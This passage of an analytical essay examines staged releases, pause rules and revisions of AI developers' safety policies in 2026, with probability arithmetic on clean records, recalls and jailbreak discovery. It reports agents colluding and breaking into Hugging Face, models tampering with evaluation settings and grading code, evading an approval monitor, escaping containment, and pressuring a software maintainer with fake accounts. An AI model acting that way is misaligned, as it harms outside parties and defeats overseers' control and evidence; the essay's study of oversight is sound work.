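| 2 June | Expansion to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers, for either new model, after a US government order |
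| 26 June | Some US organisations again (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 21 August | Business customers, who could get security scans by Mythos 5 but not use it directly |
| 1 September | The public (Fable 5.1) and vetted US organisations (Mythos 5.1) |
| 6 October | Individuals as well as organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | The public (Fable 5.2) and approved applicants (Mythos 5.2) |

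The first group came from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for companies and foundations that maintain critical software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and had learned that checking and repairing flaws was now harder than finding them. This was good evidence about the gain, g, in the sequential gamble, but much weaker evidence about the risk of misuse, because Anthropic had picked partners unlikely to misuse the model.

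The vetting also failed to keep out some unauthorized users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

The decision to go from 200 organisations to the general public is harder to follow. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that no developer it knew of, including itself, had built them yet. A week later, it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and outsiders had tested them. But its published condition was that the safeguards should reliably prevent misuse, with no measure that outsiders could use to check whether they did.

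In August, Anthropic added a stage between vetted and general access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users steer a model directly. Customers at this stage can therefore have Mythos scan their code and send them a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an attack. This seems a sound way to widen the benefits faster than the risks, at least where users need only the finished product.

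Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers of direct access for security work since October. The lowest tier, for defensive work, is open to individuals who prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days. Professionals hired to test clients' defences by attacking them can apply for the second tier, which allows up to 75 users per organisation. The third allows up to 25 users for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

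Companies that run such programmes also decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this concentration of power. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need access. In June it predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders it leaves out may have little time to prepare.

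### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of N clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^N. After N clean uses, a developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest p that remains satisfies

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

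p ≈ 3/N

A thousand clean uses therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes three million clean uses. (A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/N.)

The same formula can be written as pN = 3. To rule out a failure rate p, a developer has to run enough uses, N, that about three failures would be expected if the rate were real. That is acceptable when a failure is a wrong answer, but not when a failure would start an epidemic, because the test itself could cause the harm it was meant to rule out.

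A stage without failures is also weak evidence that a much larger stage will have few. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the bound allows up to 3k failures, so a tenfold expansion could bring 30. A model that fails once in a hundred million uses has a 97 percent chance of completing three million uses without a failure. If use then grew to a hundred million a day, the model would fail about once a day.

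Real uses are seldom independent, which weakens the bound further. If three million requests come from 1,000 people, and either all or none of each person's requests carry the danger, the developer has only 1,000 independent observations. Someone also has to notice the failures. If monitoring catches one in ten, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes 30 million uses with no detected failure. Anthropic keeps the traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests and can't be detected from any single one.

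Even a very large N doesn't measure the behaviour of people outside the sample. A criminal who finds a way round the safeguards may keep it secret until a more capable model arrives or an attack would be more profitable. Testers can imitate criminals, but only for a limited time. Before Fable 5's release, an outside bounty programme ran for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. If each hour is treated as an independent trial, that result is still consistent with one discovery every 333 hours. At that rate, attackers spending 10,000 hours a week would find about 30 jailbreaks a week. This estimate is rough, because hours of skilled work aren't interchangeable and many attackers would find the same jailbreak. Still, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards a universal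 jailbreak in a short trial.

People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Within three days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government treated this as grounds for restricting the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It proposes grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. A scale like that would be most useful if developers and governments agreed on it before the next release.

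Some behaviour appears only when many copies of a model run at once. Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, while 1,200 can form about 719,000. Testing agents one at a time, however often, does not show what they do together. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its automated audit of behaviour gives less visibility into work with multiple agents and very long tasks.

### Harm before release

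Staged release controls who can use a model, but in the summer of 2026 several models broke into outside systems during tests, with no customer involved.

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI said that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The tests therefore endangered an outside company and damaged the evidence that OpenAI would need for its next decision. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and paused part of its training.

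Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

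A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute weakens the explanation that the model acted this way only because it thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic described the original conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

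Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Four developers were affected in a few months, so one company's careless setup can't fully explain the incidents.

Better isolation would have prevented some of this, but it would not change the models' tendency to attack. Anthropic also reports progress on that tendency. Mythos 5.1 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when a task is otherwise impossible, though the company wants to test it on more such tasks. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

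If a model can reach an outside company's systems during testing, that company is exposed to the model before its release. A developer should therefore make its first staging decision before testing begins, when it chooses what the model can connect to and who checks that the isolation works.

### What a developer can take back

The US government's order of 12 June showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. The order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported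 that the government first approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions. The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Switching off access does not undo what the model has already produced:

| Stage | What the developer can still stop | What it cannot take back |
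|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Further use by staff | Effects on code, data and later models that nobody has traced |
| Outside testers and vetted organisations | Each user's access | Flaws and attack methods that users have already learned |
| General access | One user's access or the whole service | Saved answers, including any used to train a rival model |
| Open weights | The release of later versions | Every copy of this version |

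Distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's answers, can put some of that model's abilities outside its developer's control even if nobody steals the weights. Fable's classifiers are designed to detect distillation, and Fable 5.1 blocked one common method for new accounts.

Recalling released weights would require everyone who holds a copy to delete it. Suppose 1,000 people download a model, and each would delete it on request with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that every copy disappears is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, assuming nobody passed it on. If weights are stolen, the developer may not know whom to ask. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it could have withheld the next size at any stage but could not have recalled the sizes it had already published.

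## What starts, limits and ends a pause

A developer can refuse to take the next step in developing or releasing a model even if it can't undo what the model has already done. A pause rule has five parts: what triggers the pause, which activity stops, what work continues, who can order the pause, and what conditions must be met before the activity resumes.

Suppose a developer adopts the following rule. If an AI agent reaches the internet without permission, the head of security stops all training in which models use tools. Staff can keep testing safeguards on isolated machines. Training resumes once an outside team has tried for two weeks to get an agent onto the internet and failed.

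A trigger defined only as "serious risk" would require executives to agree on what counted as serious when stopping was most expensive. A rule that stopped only public release would let training continue, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. A rule that stopped all work would also stop the safety tests needed to end the pause. Exempting "safety research" without defining it would tempt staff to relabel other projects as safety research. If only the board could order a stop, an agent that escaped on a Friday night might run until Monday. A pause that lasts "until we are confident" could end the next morning even if nothing had changed.

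### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI described a pause in its internal use of one model built for long tasks. The model had learned the blind spots of the system that approved its actions and worked around it. During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. It then restored limited access.

That same day, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI said that it restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, and that staff then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release also began in late July, and OpenAI used it to attack its own research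 environments and repair them. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

A second trigger came in early August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new environments first. This order is sensible because that work produces the evidence needed to end the pause.

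Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework itself only requires OpenAI to *specify* adequate safeguards before resuming, which can take much less time than building and testing them.

OpenAI applied a different condition to its largest planned reinforcement learning run, holding it back while smaller runs and evaluations provided more evidence that the models were aligned and the safeguards worked. Its announcement did not specify what evidence would be sufficient, so outsiders could not tell how close the run was to restarting or whether OpenAI later relaxed its standard.

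OpenAI also has monitoring that alerts its safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Under a standing instruction, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the models it watches.

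Stopping when in doubt makes sense if a breach would cost far more than a false alarm. If stopping costs C and letting a real breach continue costs D, staff should stop whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C/D. For example, if idle hardware would cost $100,000 and a breach would cause $10 million of damage, the threshold is 1 percent.

### The September escape

The August measures failed on 20 September, when a research model escaped its restricted environment through a gap in the network controls and queried a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed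 the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. TechSpot reports that it covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, described it more broadly, writing that *all* inference (running a trained model) had stopped for the most capable models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Anyone checking whether OpenAI kept to the pause would need to know which description was right.

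The conditions for resuming were clearer than in August. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, though the public learned this only on 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

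Besides finding and fixing flaws, a developer needs to know how many are left. The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake would work here. Suppose two teams search independently, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The teams have found 23 different flaws between them, so about two remain. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and about 68 would remain. Related AI models may look in the same places and miss the same flaws, though, which would make the estimate too low.

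OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met its condition. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

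### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed run

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's position in August was that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained his company's slowdown by saying it had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he announced two measures at Anthropic.

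The first is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

The 14-day waiting period has a clear end, but Anthropic must decide which models advance the frontier and so trigger it. A rule like this also needs to cover snapshots saved during training. Otherwise, staff could use a nearly finished model for research before the 14 days began.

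The company can continue capability research with older models during the wait, so the delay is less than 14 days. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, two weeks of work with the old model would have taken about nine days with the new one, a delay of about five days. If the new model would make research five times as fast, the delay is about 11 days. The delay is therefore longest when the new model would speed up research the most, which is when self-improvement is most worrying.

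The second measure delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow more time for work on safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

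Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues. The group also estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates cover only the delay to capabilities. The six-week delay could be more valuable than they suggest if Anthropic's staff use the time to build much better safeguards.

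### Proposals for everyone

Neither company could slow its rivals by pausing, and many of their staff had already asked for a way to slow development across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that research.

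The request is modest, because a government could agree to it without slowing anything. But its signatories include people with a say in company strategy, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

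Voluntary coordination has legal risks because an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. If a law required every company to wait, a pause would depend less on private agreements.

Amodei now proposes such a law, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the companies' safety practices. The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing frontier development more generally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable,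 but it would have to follow a defined procedure.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei draws the line there because companies have long used AI for routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data, and a ban on all such use would go too far. But he thinks it would be dangerous to let AI build its own successors without human involvement or understanding.

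OpenAI has called for limits that rise only as developers show that their safeguards work, with perplexity as one measure. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models score lower. A regulator could forbid companies from training a model to a perplexity below 8 on an agreed set of texts until their safeguards had passed certain tests.

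Perplexity takes little compute to measure during pretraining, but it does not reliably predict what a model can do after further training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and OpenAI had to pause reinforcement learning in July. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need a second limit on what models can do after further training.

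### Too short, or too convenient?

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

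The group's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

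Amodei considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the argument about China, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

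Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. A national slowdown could fit within the American lead if a year of careful work would be enough, but if the work would take ten years, a national slowdown alone would either leave the problem unsolved or let China overtake. Amodei's promise to stop if safety proves impossible needs a test for deciding when that has happened.

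Häggström is much less patient. When Amodei proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of the two essays, Häggström compared the proposal to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the 50 to 85. If humanity is six generations of Claude models away from losing control, waiting 14 days for each would delay that by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits.

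In the fog comparison, slowing down helps only if the driver can see far enough to stop. With one second to react and firm braking, a car needs about 63 metres to stop from 85 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead would therefore stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 85 km/h. A driver who can see only one metre ahead would go over the edge at either speed. Amodei assumes that developers will see the danger coming, whereas Häggström thinks they can barely see at all. OpenAI's experience in September gives some support to Häggström's view, since the company took 15 minutes to notice the escape but hours to stop the run.

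Amodei defends the 14-day wait as a small first step, adopted as an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen it, and even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Lifland agrees that practising has some value. Häggström replies that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

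That argument is part of a wider debate about whether a leading company should stop on its own and use the decision to raise awareness. Scott Alexander opposes this, while Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have argued for it. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause alone, and Amodei argues for staying in the race because a leading company can push the others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that it also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate.

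Other critics think the plan is mainly regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit its business. They suspect that mandatory testing would shut out smaller developers and foreign open-weight models. The worry is reasonable, because compliance has fixed costs. If testing cost $20 million, it would take 0.1 percent of a year's revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, and 20 percent at one that brings in $100 million.

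That accusation fits the waiting period poorly, because the wait applies only to models well beyond the current frontier and would therefore slow the leading companies first. Amodei also wants states to be able to set stricter rules than federal law, and says that complying with federal law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The testing rules are still open to the accusation, but lawmakers could address it by exempting developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

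### Waiting for a date or for evidence

OpenAI's September pause ended when the company judged that it had enough evidence. Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait instead end on a set date, which outsiders can easily check and a model can't bring forward by behaving well in tests. But the wait ends on that date even if nobody has fixed anything.

A fixed wait is most useful for finding problems that take time to appear. If a new model has a fault that shows up about once every 30 days in ordinary use, a 14-day wait would miss it 63 percent of the time, a 60-day wait 14 percent and a 90-day wait 5 percent. The wait only works if people use and watch the model during it, so the rule must let some use continue. That use carries a danger, which is the state hazard in Gan's model.

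Evidence is better than a fixed time limit for deciding whether a known problem is solved. Suppose a flaw will take either two months or ten to fix, and both are equally likely. A six-month pause would be four months too long in the first case and four months too short in the second. A developer with a perfect test would also wait six months on average, but would never resume before the flaw was fixed.

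Real tests make mistakes, and a developer that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants gives them many chances to do so. If the developer runs a monthly test that passes a flawed system 20 percent of the time, and always passes a repaired one, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for resuming | Average pause | Chance of resuming with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| After six months, without a test | 6 months | 50% |
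| After passing a perfect test | 6 months | 0% |
| After the first pass on the imperfect test | 3.1 months | 53% |
| After three passes in a row on the imperfect test | 7.7 months | 2% |

Resuming development after the first pass is slightly riskier than resuming after six months regardless of the evidence. Requiring three passes in a row nearly removes the risk, as long as the test's errors are independent. If the system passes because it recognises the test, the errors are not independent, and requiring more passes does not reduce the risk.

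The stopping models mostly favour using evidence to decide when a pause ends. Bostrom's best plan when the launch risk is unknown and Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit both respond to new evidence. In Gan's model, a wait in which nobody learns anything only prolongs the danger from AI models already in use. In these models, the passing of a set number of days is not in itself a reason to resume.

All three, however, assume a decision-maker who reads the evidence honestly. A company that loses money every week it pauses has a reason to judge the evidence good enough, which is the best argument for adding a minimum wait that the company cannot shorten. A regulator could require a pause of at least 60 days and then extend it until the developer had passed tests chosen in advance.

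Anthropic's delayed training run already combines the two approaches, with a minimum delay of six weeks and an extension if progress falls short. But Anthropic decides whether its own progress is satisfactory, which is a weakness. It could publish the tests it expects to pass before January and, before pretraining begins, let its embedded evaluators say whether it has passed them.

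## How thresholds and pause commitments are revised

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it. Capability thresholds and tests for ending a pause are therefore useful only if the company still applies them when complying turns out to be slow or expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of such changes, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

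### Nine versions of one policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, planning to fill them in as models improved. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them.

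| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, set tests, a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds, including one for AI research; a reasoned case in place of set tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A narrower security standard |
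| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; company plans separate from industry recommendations; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
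| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A narrower research threshold; unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page.

Some of the early changes removed triggers. Version 1.0 required stricter safeguards (ASL-3) for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability didn't justify ASL-3, so version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time the company built models at the current one. Anthropic's explanation was that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels.

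Other changes are harder to classify as tighter or looser. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it significantly helped a team with expert support make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to substitute for a scarce specialist. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing its specialist might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

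In May 2025, Anthropic clearly loosened the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard had covered theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

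Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little risk. This argument doesn't account for an insider posting stolen weights online, which would also give many people a model without safeguards, and nobody could recall it.

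In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered technical employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available, so the narrower standard, which excluded them, was also the one the company could meet.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Karnofsky led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For risks involving weapons, the company plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

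GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. Under the rewrite, it starts from a lower level and will go higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not weaken any protection already in place.

Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost commitment. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report must explain how its models compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

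Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with deadlines but no penalty for missing them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, and was moderately confident it would succeed. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October. This is some evidence that a goal can work without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

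Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. The two commitments that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
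- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

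A single careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, and so is a lack of strong evidence that a competitor is careful. Suppose five competitors are close to such a model, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence that any one of them is careful. If those chances are independent, it will have the evidence for all five only 33 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

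Karnofsky expects the appendix to have little effect, good or bad, because a company rarely knows which models its competitors use internally or how well they protect them.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

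Competition alone doesn't establish that a careful company makes the world less safe by pausing. Suppose the company adds a hazard of 0.02 a year and two careless rivals add 0.05 each, for a total of 0.12. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.10. The world becomes less safe only if the company's absence raises each rival's hazard by more than 0.01, or a fifth. That could happen if the rivals had relied on its safety research, or if its customers and staff moved to them and they sped up.

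Karnofsky thinks a pause today would help rivals raise money and recruit, while making Anthropic look deluded. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to race but both would prefer that neither did. He says some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. An offer of mutual restraint won't persuade such a company if it would rather race than have everyone slow down.

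Karnofsky says the old policy also distorted the evidence. The next levels seemed to require security against state hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to build that security in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, though he was under that pressure himself.

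### What models of a race imply

Conclusions about stopping alone differ between models of racing developers because the models rest on different assumptions about who bears the danger and what the winner gets.

In Gan's model, three companies race for a commercial prize and share the danger. When one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. Restraint by one company therefore doesn't backfire in this model, but it reduces risk much less than a rule binding all three would. But the three companies are assumed to be equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the claim about careless rivals.

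In Gan's main case, the prize works strongly against a voluntary pause. Without the prize, a company would accept another month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.0075. With the prize, the reduction has to be 0.083, eleven times as large. Safety spending reduces the risk much less than slowing down together. If all three companies put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent under a common limit on research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

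In an older model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), which Gan cites, each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winning team was. This model comes closest to Anthropic's worry, because a careful team that drops out can't win. But an extra competitor can push every team to take more risks, so a team's departure may make the others more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the leader waits if the shared danger is high enough, even without having promised to.

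The best support for Anthropic's argument comes from a two-country model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower is six months behind the leader, and its safety research is half as productive. If the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the global chance rises. This is because the cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets the less careful follower catch up.

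In the same model, a leader can also pause for some time before the follower catches up. The follower gets 81 percent of its early progress by copying the leader, so it slows down as there is less left to copy, and it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader could use those months for safety work. Appendix A still requires Anthropic to delay in roughly this situation.

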